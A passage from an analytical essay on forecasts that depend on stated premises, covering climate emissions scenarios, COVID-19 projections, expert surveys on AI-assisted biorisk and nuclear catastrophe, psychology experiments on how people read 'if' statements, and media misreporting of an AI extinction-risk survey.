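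(For 2017, the paper's text gives 63 and 48 instead.) The experts clearly didn't think all emissions levels were equally likely. They also disagreed widely, and three had medians below zero even in the baseline, meaning that people would remove more CO2 than they emit.

It isn't clear how far the Paris question was conditional. Ho and colleagues describe it as assuming that governments implement the agreement, but they asked experts for "a realistic trajectory for future greenhouse gas emissions", given the current status of climate policies. An expert who expected governments to break their promises could have included those failures in her answer, making it close to an unconditional forecast, while one who assumed the agreement would be fulfilled would have given a conditional one. They also report that some of the people they approached refused to take part because they objected to giving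 scenarios probabilities, so the results leave out that side of the dispute.

Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021), at the research institute Resources for the Future, needed an unconditional forecast to calculate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one extra tonne of CO2. That damage depends on how warm the world will already be, and therefore on future emissions. They asked experts to forecast emissions both under existing policies and with policies changing as the experts expected. Comparing the two answers shows how much the forecast depends on expected policy changes. They used the version with changing policies, together with probabilistic projections of population and economic growth over several centuries.

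Researchers can also keep the existing scenarios and attach weights to them. Venmans and Carr (2022) do this to produce a single distribution of future temperatures for financial stress tests. Suppose that the chance of exceeding 3 °C in 2100 is 75% with high emissions, 45% with medium emissions and 2% with low emissions. The law of total probability then gives:

| Weights (high, medium, low) | Chance of exceeding 3 °C |
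|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 38% |
| 5%, 35%, 60% | 21% |

Two people who agree completely about the climate can therefore give risk estimates that differ by almost a factor of two. The scenarios form a partition only if each one represents a range of similar futures.

Some analysts take scenario weights from computer models of the economy instead of asking experts. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* does this with five sets of simulations from four models. But a model's probabilities depend on the policies it assumes, so a full distribution of emissions is still a conditional forecast if the model assumes no new climate policy. In Ho and colleagues' comparison, six economic models gave typical emissions of 87 billion tonnes in 2100 without strong climate policy, compared with 58 billion for the experts.

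### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Confusion about one premise, the RCP8.5 pathway, lasted more than a decade. In this pathway, published in 2011, greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. CO2 emissions triple and coal use grows fivefold. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) explains that the pathway's designers chose it to represent the high end of the "baseline" scenarios then available, which assumed no further efforts to limit climate change. It was at about the 90th percentile of these scenarios, and other baselines had much lower emissions.

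Many people came to present RCP8.5 as the most likely "business as usual" future. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. "Business as usual" combined a premise, that there would be no new climate policy, with a prediction of what would follow. Even someone certain of the premise had no good reason to expect RCP8.5.

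In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the worst-case emissions pathway. Hausfather and Ritchie argued in 2019 that business as usual would now lead to about 3 °C of warming, and in 2020 Hausfather and Peters urged researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome.

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 in 2020 because it matched total emissions since 2005 better than the other pathways. Inside Climate News' *The Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming Tracks Closely With Actual Emissions* reported their argument and climate scientist Pep Canadell's view that emissions would grow little over the coming years. A good match over 15 years supports using a pathway for the near future, but it is weak evidence about 2100, because the pathways differ only slightly at first and RCP8.5's very large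 growth in coal use comes later.

Van Vuuren and colleagues now call the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "implausible". They cite cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, compares the old extreme scenario with two of its replacements:

| | CO2 emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (5th to 95th percentile) |
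|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | 126 | 4.6 °C (3.5 to 6.2) |
| New High scenario | 55 | 3.3 °C (2.6 to 4.4) |
| New Medium scenario | 34 | 2.9 °C (2.2 to 3.9) |

Every scenario in the new set includes climate policy. High assumes that governments roll back existing policies, and Medium keeps policies as they were in 2025. Medium could easily become the next "business as usual" scenario, although its designers warn against treating it as the most likely outcome.

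The critic Roger Pielke Jr. presents the change as a retreat in *The Retreat Continues* (2026), where he says that the designers also found SSP3-7.0, the next-highest of the old scenarios, implausible. Their statement names only SSP5-8.5, but his reading is reasonable, since they set the High scenario "as high as plausible" and it has about a quarter less cumulative CO2 than SSP3-7.0. President Trump went further and posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG!" The claim that the world was heading for RCP8.5 was wrong, but a projection of what would happen under RCP8.5 can still be correct if the world emits less.

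Warming under today's policies is about 1.7 °C lower than under SSP5-8.5, but Hausfather and colleagues attribute only about 0.7 °C of this difference to progress on climate policy and cheaper clean energy. They get this figure by replacing SSP5-8.5, an extreme scenario, with the average of the published baselines, which reached about 3.5 °C. They accept that nobody can know what would have happened without this progress.

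The new scenarios change how much weight each conditional answer in the older elicitations deserves, but not the answers themselves. Suppose one of Zickfeld and colleagues' experts gave a collapse of the Atlantic circulation a 5% chance at 2 °C, 40% at 4 °C and 90% at 6 °C. If she thought these temperatures 40%, 40% and 20% likely, her overall probability of collapse was 36%. If she now thinks them 60%, 38% and 2% likely, it falls to 20%, although her view of how the ocean responds to warming has not changed.

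Bamber and colleagues' 5 °C premise is now above the 95th percentile for 2100 even in the High scenario, which alone makes their 2-metre sea-level rise by that date harder to justify as a planning figure. But warming continues after 2100 in that scenario, and by 2150 temperatures come close to those the old extreme scenarios reached in 2100. The experts' answers for 5 °C are therefore still useful for planning a port that has to last until 2150.

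## Pandemic and nuclear forecasts under stated capabilities and policies

Climate scenarios cover decades, so planners have time to replace one that no longer fits. In an epidemic, the assumptions behind a projection can become false within weeks, sometimes because governments and the public act on the projection.

### Report 9 and the 510,000 deaths

On 16 March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London published estimates of how many people COVID-19 would kill under different policies. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Report 9*, simulated individual people mixing in households, schools and workplaces. They assumed that each case would at first infect 2.4 other people on average, and that 0.9% of infected people would die. These were their results for Great Britain:

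| Premise | Deaths |
|---|---|
| No control measures, and no spontaneous change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: isolation of cases, quarantine of their households, and distancing by people over 70 | About 250,000 |
| Suppression: distancing by everyone and isolation of cases, with household quarantine, school closures or both | 8,700 to 100,000 over two years |

Ferguson and colleagues called the first premise unlikely and wrote that people would very probably change their behaviour even if no government told them to. Ferguson later told the New Statesman that 500,000 deaths were "never really going to happen". He said the 250,000 figure was the one that changed policy, because it meant that measures short of a lockdown would still put an unsustainable load on hospitals. It seems right to use such a table to compare policies a government can choose, such as mitigation and suppression,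 since it can't choose whether people react to an epidemic.

The first row still matters as the baseline for measuring what a policy achieves. Subtracting the second row from the first suggests that mitigation saves 260,000 lives. But if people's voluntary precautions would have cut the death toll to 350,000 without any policy, and 250,000 people would still have died under mitigation, then the policy would have saved only 100,000 lives. The voluntary precautions would have saved the other 160,000.

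Commentators soon treated the estimates for different scenarios as successive forecasts. When Ferguson said that COVID-19 would probably kill fewer than 20,000 people in the UK, the writer Alex Berenson called it "a remarkable turn", as TheBlaze reported. National Review replied that this figure and the earlier one belonged to different scenarios. Britain had by then adopted suppression, and several of the original suppression scenarios already had fewer than 20,000 deaths.

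The claim that Ferguson had predicted 500,000 deaths was still spreading on social media that autumn, and The Ferret's *Fact check* (2020) rated it false. The verdict is right, but the fact-checkers described the figure as what would happen if the government took no action, and left out the assumption about the public's behaviour. They also called such figures upper limits. The 510,000 was not an upper limit, because Ferguson and colleagues got 550,000 when they assumed that each case infects 2.6 others, and they didn't count deaths that would occur because hospitals were full.

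Britain did lock down, so the suppression row is the fairer comparison for the actual death toll. AIER, an American free-market research institute, made that comparison a year later, when the UK had recorded a little over 125,000 deaths. This was more than in any of the suppression scenarios in the table, and AIER concluded that Ferguson had severely overestimated how well such measures work.

This is a better criticism, but it holds only if the government followed the simulated policy. In the simulations, distancing resumes whenever weekly admissions of COVID-19 patients to intensive care pass a set number. A government that waited longer would see more deaths even if Ferguson's estimates of the measures' effects were perfect. The more contagious Alpha variant, which appeared later in 2020, would also have increased deaths.

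### Scoring projections when no scenario comes true

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, founded in December 2020, made this kind of comparison much more systematic. It asked several teams of modellers to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths 12 to 52 weeks ahead under the same scenarios, and combined the results. Members of the Hub assessed 14 published rounds of these projections in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023).

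In nearly every round, the organisers took two uncertain factors, gave each a low and a high value, and combined them to make four scenarios. One factor might be vaccination, at 70% or 80% of the population, and the other how contagious a new variant was. They usually wanted the true value to fall between the low and high values, and it did for 14 of the 19 factors they could check. They couldn't check some of the others, such as compliance with distancing rules, because they found no suitable data.

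New variants were a bigger problem. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant not included in the scenarios became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The organisers abandoned another round before publication because Omicron had arrived.

A bad projection could therefore mean that the premise was false or that the modellers were wrong about what would follow from it. Howerton and colleagues wanted to measure only the second kind of error, so they selected the projections to score in two steps:

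1. They dropped every week after an unforeseen variant had reached half of US infections, which removed 79 of 400 weeks.
2. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario whose assumptions had turned out closest to the truth. If they couldn't choose between two, they kept both and gave them equal weight.

This left 31% of all the combinations of scenario and week. They scored these with a rule that rewards narrow ranges but penalises misses. For a 95% range, the score is

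width of the range + 40 × distance by which the truth falls outside it

and lower is better. If a team projects 10,000 to 20,000 hospital admissions, it scores 10,000 when the truth is 15,000 and 50,000 when the truth is 21,000. The full score combines 11 such ranges with the error of the median.

The combined projections scored 39% to 58% better than an assumption that numbers would stay the same. Their 95% ranges contained the actual value about 79% of the time, compared with about 41% for a typical single team. Forecasts made four weeks ahead did better, with scores about a third to a half lower (lower is better), but those forecasters usually had much more recent data.

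Howerton and colleagues chose the scenario afterwards, but their choice is less suspect because they based it on vaccination and variants, without looking at which projection had done best. They acknowledge that it still gives the Hub an advantage, since ordinary forecasters can't submit four answers. However, the closest scenario may not be very close. If 74% of people were vaccinated, they would keep the 70% scenario and attribute any error caused by the four-point difference to the modellers.

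If the selection had worked perfectly, the selected projections should have scored best in all 42 comparisons, but they did in only 24. In the other 18, projections with less accurate assumptions or from discarded weeks did at least as well, so some of the Hub's successes were probably luck.

The reverse happened with the Delta variant in 2021, when the scenarios bracketed how contagious Delta was but the teams missed both the size and the timing of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and that people changed their behaviour during a quiet early summer. The scenarios' premise was accurate but omitted other factors that mattered just as much.

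One suggestion for a better test is to rerun the models with the values that researchers now know to be correct. The premise would then match what happened, so nobody would have to pick the nearest scenario. This suits computer models because researchers can keep other later knowledge out of them, whereas a panel of experts can't forget how the epidemic went.

Officials used the Hub's projections to decide whether to recommend updated boosters widely from September 2022. They needed to know what difference the policy would make, and even a rerun couldn't test that.

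### Paying forecasters to predict each other

To reward good answers to questions of this kind, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, pay each forecaster according to how close her forecast is to the median forecast of a separate group. If she expects that group to try to forecast accurately, her best strategy is to do the same.

The researchers first tested the method on questions that would soon have answers. In June 2021, 1,284 members of the public made ten forecasts for the end of the month, on subjects such as the weather, share prices and COVID-19 cases. The researchers offered some participants prizes for accuracy, others prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the rest a lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used the whole range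 of each forecast, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group.

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues had also recruited two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters. Each person estimated how many Americans COVID-19 would kill in 2020, and then how many under each of 11 policies and two packages of policies. They had to assume that the government adopted the policy immediately and that nothing else changed. The researchers added this condition so that nobody would treat a mask mandate as a sign of soaring deaths.

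The two teams never communicated, but their rankings of the 13 options were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. Together they expected a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save over 40,000 lives that year. They thought the mask mandate alone would save about 30,000 lives and a $20 billion vaccine prize would save almost none.

The agreement is good evidence that the answers weren't noise and that a third team of the same kind would probably have produced a similar ranking. It is much weaker evidence that the ranking was correct, because both teams drew on published epidemiological models and news stories and could easily have made the same mistakes. Some agreement was also to be expected. The package contained both the mask mandate and the stay-at-home order, so two teams who knew nothing about masks would still have ranked the package above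 either measure alone.

One set of forecasts, for American pandemic deaths, could be checked against the outcome. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000, and the true figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Such errors need not change the ranking of policies. If each policy prevents a fixed share of deaths, a higher total raises the number of lives saved by every policy in the same proportion, though the original estimates of lives saved would still be too low.

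Some later research supports the forecasters' view that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would achieve little. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that the order they described was stricter than many that American states issued.

The payment rule can also discourage honest answers from a forecaster who knows more than the others. A forecaster who expected 379,000 deaths, but thought the other team would miss this, would earn more by saying 280,000. Of the 19 forecasters who answered a follow-up survey, seven said they had sometimes reported a forecast that differed, typically slightly, from their exact belief. In principle, everyone could agree on a lazy guess, since nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. The method therefore needs at least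 some forecasters whom the others trust to make a careful estimate.

Karger and colleagues estimated a policy's effect by subtracting the forecast with the policy from the unconditional forecast. This can understate the effect, because the unconditional forecast already allows for the chance that the policy will happen anyway. Suppose a forecaster expects 280,000 deaths overall and 250,000 with an immediate mask mandate, and sees a 30% chance that a mandate will come soon enough to work just as well. She must then expect about 293,000 deaths without one, so she expects the mandate to save about 43,000 lives, but the subtraction gives only 30,000. Karger and colleagues suggest asking a third question about what would happen if the government didn't act.

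Two of the same researchers and a colleague later wrote, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), that reciprocal scoring has no objective truth to check forecasts against, "only intersubjective truth", and advised treating such scores warily. The experiment with the public shows that the method works for forecasts a few weeks ahead. No experiment can directly check the assumption that it works as well for policies that nobody adopts.

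### AI and human-caused epidemics

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters whether AI might help people to cause an epidemic. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, with and without various premises about what AI could do. The median expert's answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

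| Premise | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test by early 2026 | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The order of the second and third rows is surprising, because an AI system that helps half of all non-experts make a live virus sounds more dangerous than one that does well on a test. The difference is small and these are medians, but the experts may have been reacting more to the general idea of dangerous AI than to the details of each premise.

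Most of the experts thought AI would reach the stated capabilities between 2030 and 2040. But in April 2025, soon after the survey, the Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave the virology test to OpenAI's o3 model, and it matched the top team. Newer models score far above expert virologists.

This makes the 0.3% out of date by the experts' own standards. If a coherent expert puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test, she can think AI is at most 20% likely to pass (0.3 ÷ 1.5), and 20% is possible only if she puts the risk at zero when AI fails. Her 0.3% is therefore mostly an average over futures in which AI doesn't pass. If she learns only that AI has passed, she should raise her estimate to 1.5%.

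In practice, though, forecasters seldom learn one piece of evidence in isolation. Some months later the Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although the definition now also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The result shows that a well-informed group could know how capable AI had become and still put the risk far below 1.5%. It doesn't show that the first panel failed to update, because the respondents were different people.

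The second panel also forecast the results of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The forecasters expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to succeed, but only 6.6% of the first (about five people) and 5.2% of the second (about four) did.

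After learning this, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimates of the risk, nine raised them and 30 left them unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A single expert could consistently hold all of these views. Suppose that, before AI passed the virology test, she thought a pass would mean a 60% chance that AI gives novices real help in the laboratory. She puts the risk at 2.3% if AI helps them and 0.3% if it doesn't, so her estimate given a pass is 1.5%. If she then learns that AI has passed but doesn't help novices, she should return to 0.3%. The first survey had no question about that case. Its question was conditional on a test score, which the experts presumably cared about mainly as a sign of practical help.

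However, she shouldn't return all the way to her earlier forecast because of this experiment. Nine successes are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and the novices used models from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about the much better models people use at the end of 2026.

Parry and colleagues prepared for this by asking forecasters about a repeat of the experiment with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, the figure would be 1.3%. The novices' success rate is closer to what matters than a test score is, and another experiment could measure it. The forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030, but the first panel also underestimated the pace of progress.

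The two panels' conditional forecasts are hard to reconcile. The second panel thought that a fivefold improvement in actual laboratory work would roughly double the risk, while the first thought that a good test score would multiply it by five. The panels had different members and used different definitions, but the first panel may also have inflated its forecast because it was supposing something vivid. Laboratory experiments on imagination found that this can happen.

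The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% with safeguards has a different weakness, which is that the panel assessed the safeguards as a package. Developers would have to keep the most capable models' weights private and stop users from getting round their restrictions, and companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA would have to screen customers and orders. A government can't tell from the panel's forecasts which part to adopt first. The experts may also have treated the safeguards as a sign of something else, such as a narrowly averted attack or an unusually competent government.

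### Nuclear catastrophe by 2045

The Institute's researchers had dealt with this problem more explicitly a year earlier. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. They defined a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents in which nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people within five years. The median expert gave this a 5% chance by 2045, the median superforecaster gave it 1%, and members of the American public gave it 10%.

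In the first of two questionnaires, participants judged how likely various events were by 2030, and how likely a catastrophe would be with and without each one. The first three columns below give the experts' answers for three of the events. Multiplying the second by the third gives the share of the total risk that lies in futures where the event happens:

| Event by 2030 | Chance | Effect on the risk | Share of total risk |
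|---|---|---|---|
| Violent conflict between Russia and NATO | 5% | Triples it | 15% |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | Doubles it | 50% |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | Raises it by half | 38% |

The shares overlap because more than one of the events could happen, and they are rough because they combine medians. A war between Russia and NATO would change the experts' estimate the most, but an invasion of Taiwan accounts for much more of the total because the experts think it is five times as likely.

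On these figures, an expert who learned that no invasion would happen by 2030 should lower her estimate from 5% to 3.3%, a fall of about a third rather than a half. Because these are ordinary conditional forecasts, part of that fall would reflect what the news implied about relations between China and the United States, not the effect of preventing an invasion.

In the second questionnaire, which was about policies, Williams and colleagues told participants to consider only causal effects. For an arms-control agreement between Russia and the United States, for example, participants were to consider the effect of removing weapons but not treat the agreement as a sign of better relations.

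The two clear favourites were a secure communications network and "failsafe reviews". The network would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states reach each other in a crisis, and in the reviews each of those states would look for ways someone could use its weapons by accident or mistake. The median expert thought the network would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 25%, the reviews by 20%, and all six general policies in the questionnaire together by half. Superforecasters put these reductions at 15%, 10% and 42%.

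These forecasts can be read as causal estimates, though they are opinions about effects that nobody has measured. They are also causal only to the extent that participants separated a policy's effects from other changes its adoption would suggest. Someone asked to imagine North Korea and the United States joining the same network may find it hard not to imagine friendlier governments as well. Williams and colleagues could have measured this by omitting the instruction for a random half of the participants. If that half had expected larger benefits, the difference would have shown how much of a policy's expected benefit normally comes from those other changes.

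Readers of the summary could also easily miss this instruction, because the caption to the chart of policy effects describes them as changes in probability "conditional on policy implementation", which participants were told not to report. According to the same summary, an invasion of Taiwan would double the risk and the six policies would halve it. Only the second figure is an estimate of a causal effect, so the two would not necessarily cancel out, though a reader could reasonably suppose that they would.

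A policy's effect may depend on how it comes about. A hotline is most useful to leaders who are willing to use it, and they are also the most likely to agree to one. If participants averaged over the world as it is, they may have underestimated the hotline network's effect in the places where it might be built. A donor has to consider an even narrower set of cases, in which governments adopt the policy only because someone paid for a campaign.

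Williams and colleagues did ask how much $500 million for such a campaign would help. Multiplying the increase in the chance of adoption by the reduction in risk gives a rough value for the money:

| | Chance of adoption | With $500 million | Reduction in risk if adopted | Gain from funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, experts | 15% | 25% | 1.25 points | 0.125 points |
| Failsafe reviews, experts | 15% | 30% | 1 point | 0.15 points |
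| Network, superforecasters | 10% | 18% | 0.15 points | 0.012 points |
| Failsafe reviews, superforecasters | 7% | 10% | 0.1 points | 0.003 points |

Failsafe reviews are the better use of the money by the experts' figures, although the experts think the network would do more good if it existed. The network is the better use by the superforecasters' figures. The groups' estimates of the value of their best option also differ by more than a factor of ten. A catastrophe kills at least 10 million people, so reducing its probability by 0.15 percentage points saves at least 15,000 lives on average, while a reduction of 0.012 points saves at least 1,200. Most of this gap comes from the unconditional forecasts of 5% and 1%, so a donor who saw only the percentage reductions would think the two groups nearly agreed.

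Nobody can score the main forecasts until 2045, so Williams and colleagues also used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict the median expert's answers. These predictions show who understands the field's opinions, whether or not those opinions are right.

People would still disagree about policy if they had better forecasts. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) quotes an account of the Cuban missile crisis in which hawks wanted the option most likely to force the missiles out, while doves wanted the option with the least risk of nuclear war. Both sides could have agreed, for example, that an air strike had a 90% chance of removing the missiles and a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, and that a blockade had a 60% chance of removing them and a 2% chance of starting one. The hawks would still have chosen the strike, and the doves would still have chosen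 the blockade.

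## How readers understand results that rest on a premise

Some commentators who presented the 510,000 deaths as a forecast may have wanted to discredit the lockdown. But psychologists have found that people with no stake in the answer also disagree about what a simple "if" sentence means.

### What people take "if" to mean

Evans, Handley and Over (2003), in *Conditionals and conditional probability*, ran three experiments in which they told people how many cards of each kind a pack contained, then asked how likely an "if" sentence about a card was to be true. López-Astorga, Ragni and Johnson-Laird (2021), in *The probability of conditionals*, give an example from the study. The pack had 1 yellow circle, 4 yellow diamonds, 16 red circles and 16 red diamonds, and the sentence was "If the card is yellow then it has a circle printed on it". People could read this in three ways:

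| Reading | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Of the yellow cards, how many have circles? | 1 in 5 | 20% |
| Of all the cards, how many are yellow with a circle? | 1 in 37 | 3% |
| Of all the cards, how many are not yellow diamonds? | 33 in 37 | 89% |

Readers can interpret the probability of an "if" sentence in three ways. The first is the conditional probability, which is the probability of the outcome given that the premise is true. The second is the joint probability, which is the probability that the premise and the outcome are both true. The third comes from elementary logic, which counts an "if" sentence as false only when the premise is true and the outcome is false. Evans and colleagues could rule out the third reading. About half of their participants used the conditional probability, and most of the others used the joint probability.

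In another experiment from 2003, Oberauer and Wilhelm described 2,000 cards, of which 1,000 had the letter A and 900 of those were red. For "If a card has an A then it is red", the conditional probability is 90% and the joint probability is 45%. Across this and similar packs, 52% of adults and 23% of adolescents gave answers that fitted the conditional probability.

Practice makes the conditional reading more common. *How people interpret conditionals* (Fugard et al., 2011) reports two experiments, with 66 and 65 people, in which each person judged 71 dice. For each die, they saw the coloured shapes on its six sides and said how sure they were that an "if" sentence would hold for the side that landed upwards. The share who gave the conditional probability rose from about 40% at the start to nearly 80% at the end, and most of those who switched had begun with the joint probability. Someone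 reading a news story about a survey gets no such practice, so the early answers are probably a better guide to how readers behave.

Psychologists disagree about why people give the joint probability. Over and Evans (2003), in *The probability of conditionals*, argue that people suppose the premise and then compare the cases where the outcome follows with the cases where it doesn't, but that some people forget the second group. López-Astorga and colleagues favour Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, in which people first picture only the case that makes the sentence true, a yellow card with a circle, and estimate how common it is in the whole pack. With more thought, they also picture the yellow cards with diamonds, and then consider yellow cards alone.

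Fugard and colleagues found that conditional answers took about half a second longer, which fits the theory of mental models. But people who skip a stage should also answer faster, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Oberauer, Geiger and colleagues (2007), reported in *Two meanings of "if"?*, which López-Astorga and colleagues say ruled out a forgotten second stage as the cause. López-Astorga and colleagues also argue that if fewer than half of participants start with the conditional reading and more adopt it during the experiment, those who switch are learning it, so it can't simply be what "if" means to them.

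The wording of the question also affects how people interpret it. When Girotto and Johnson-Laird asked participants to think aloud about the probability that "if Paolo has the 8 then he has the 3", the participants immediately turned it into the question of how likely Paolo is to have the 3 if he has the 8. To avoid this, the researchers asked instead how likely someone else's "if" statement was to be true. This time, 50% gave the joint probability and 42% gave the conditional one. Respondents to a survey that says "Suppose that human-level AI exists by 2040. How likely is a catastrophe?" are therefore probably less prone to mistake the conditional probability for the joint one than people who later read the result as a single "if" sentence.

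Results for real events are mixed. Singmann and colleagues asked people about sentences such as "If Greece leaves the Euro then Italy will too". López-Astorga and colleagues analyzed the data and found that people's answers were closer to their own conditional probability about 63% of the time and closer to their joint probability about 37%. In *The probability of causal conditionals* (2007), Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked about events with an obvious causal link, such as football stars wearing a new boot and sales of the boot rising. The answers again followed the conditional probability, and no distinct group gave the joint probability.

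The difference would matter to someone who reads that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if human-level AI exists by 2040. If he takes the 10% as the chance that both things happen, and thinks such AI has a 50% chance of existing by then, he will conclude that the chance of catastrophe if it does exist is 20%, twice what the expert meant. The experiments are only indirect evidence that readers do this, because participants saw the cases and gave a probability, whereas a reader sees the probability and has to work out which cases it covers.

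### Predictions and projections

To keep premises visible, the IPCC distinguishes projections, which depend on a scenario, from predictions of what will actually happen. Bray and von Storch (2009), in *“Prediction” or “Projection”?*, tested whether climate scientists follow this usage. Contrary to the IPCC's guidelines, about 29% of respondents associated probable developments with projections, and about 20% associated merely possible developments with predictions.

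The figures come from a 2008 survey that the same researchers describe in *CliSci2008* (Bray and von Storch, 2010). They invited people who had published on climate change or worked at climate research institutes, without drawing a random sample. When they repeated the questions in 2013, the figures changed little, to 28% and 16%, according to a blog post with the same title as the paper (Bray, 2013).

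These percentages may exaggerate the confusion. The middle of a projected range is roughly the most probable outcome if the scenario holds, so a scientist could understand the premise and still associate "the most probable outcome" with a projection. In the comments on Bray's post, the climate scientist Roger Pielke Sr. argued that projections are simply "what if" predictions and that using a separate word for them causes confusion. Von Storch replied that terminology is a matter of agreement and that distinguishing the possible from the probable is useful. Both clearly understood that the results depended on a scenario.

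Another of Bray's questions is a better test because it asked what scientists produce when they run a climate model on a scenario. About 35% of those with up to five years' experience said they produce a prediction, compared with 15% of those with more than 15 years. Among scientists who had worked with the IPCC, 12% gave that answer, compared with 23% of the rest.

McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti (2015) interviewed 43 people for *The unseen uncertainties in climate change* to test how they understood scenario results in a well-known graph from the IPCC's 2007 report. The graph has a coloured line for the warming in each emissions scenario and shading for the disagreement between climate models. Three interviewees were climate scientists, and the other 40 included members of parliament, officials, journalists, graphic designers and academics from other fields.

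None of those 40 could clearly separate uncertainty about emissions from uncertainty about the climate. Much of the spread came from different assumptions about what people would do, but many thought that each coloured line was a different model. They therefore blamed the whole spread on the scientists, and some concluded that the errors were "huge" or the data meaningless. Many also mistook the lowest line, an idealised case in which greenhouse gas concentrations stayed at their 2000 level, for the best available outcome.

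The interviewees could read numbers off the graph fairly well, with an average score of 0.76 out of 1, but scored only about 0.29 for understanding it. The caption named the scenarios only by codes such as "A1B", so a newcomer couldn't learn the premise from it. McMahon and colleagues didn't test a second version of the graph, so we can't tell how much of the trouble came from the codes, the overlapping colours or the idea of a scenario. They also recruited volunteers by email and don't claim that the results apply to policy-makers in general.

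### The 5% chance of extinction

Newspaper readers had even less information when AI Impacts published its 2023 survey in January 2024. The median probability of "extremely bad" outcomes was 5%, assuming HLMI exists. The median was also 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, in a question that had no premise. AI Impacts' own announcement, which DailyAI quotes, gave a median of "5% or more on advanced AI leading to human extinction or similar".

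Journalists often dropped the "or similar". IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reported an average estimate of 5% for the chance that AI advances cause human extinction. But a respondent who sees a 1% chance of extinction and a 4% chance of permanent disempowerment would answer 5%, and the article would overstate her estimate of extinction fivefold. AI Impacts later accepted that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, partly because "extinction" may make readers think of different causes. It also sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the 5%.

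Business Insider also left out the assumption that HLMI will exist. It reported that almost 58% of the researchers put the threat of "human extinction or other extremely bad outcomes" at around 5%, which matches the wording of the question about HLMI but doesn't mention HLMI. The article changed "at least 5%" to "around 5%" as well. Since 38% of respondents gave 10% or more, only about 20% can have given a figure close to 5%.

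The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* kept a premise but changed it to AI becoming smarter than humans, which it called superintelligence. People often use that word for AI far beyond human ability, whereas HLMI only has to outperform human workers. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* quoted the extinction question accurately but called the 5% a mean, when the mean was 16.2%.

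Readers also had trouble with the question about losing control of AI. A Gizmodo caption says that "some researchers" gave it at least a 10% chance, when 51% of respondents did. In an online debate about the 2022 survey, someone warning about AI cited the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes as if it were the share for human inability to control AI, which a separate question covered.

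Leaving out the HLMI premise did little harm to the headline figure only because the extinction question without a premise happened to have the same median. The means were far apart, so a newspaper that reported means and confused the two questions would have been badly wrong. Leaving out the word "disempowerment" probably misled more readers than leaving out the premise did.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism from researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He declined to take part in the survey because many of the questions seemed to him to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume HLMI, saying almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion.

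This is a fair objection to quoting the HLMI result without its premise, but it doesn't apply to the extinction questions, because respondents weren't told to assume HLMI when answering them. The article introduces the 5% as the answer to an extinction question and then gives Dietterich's objection, so a reader could easily conclude that the 5% depended on the premise.

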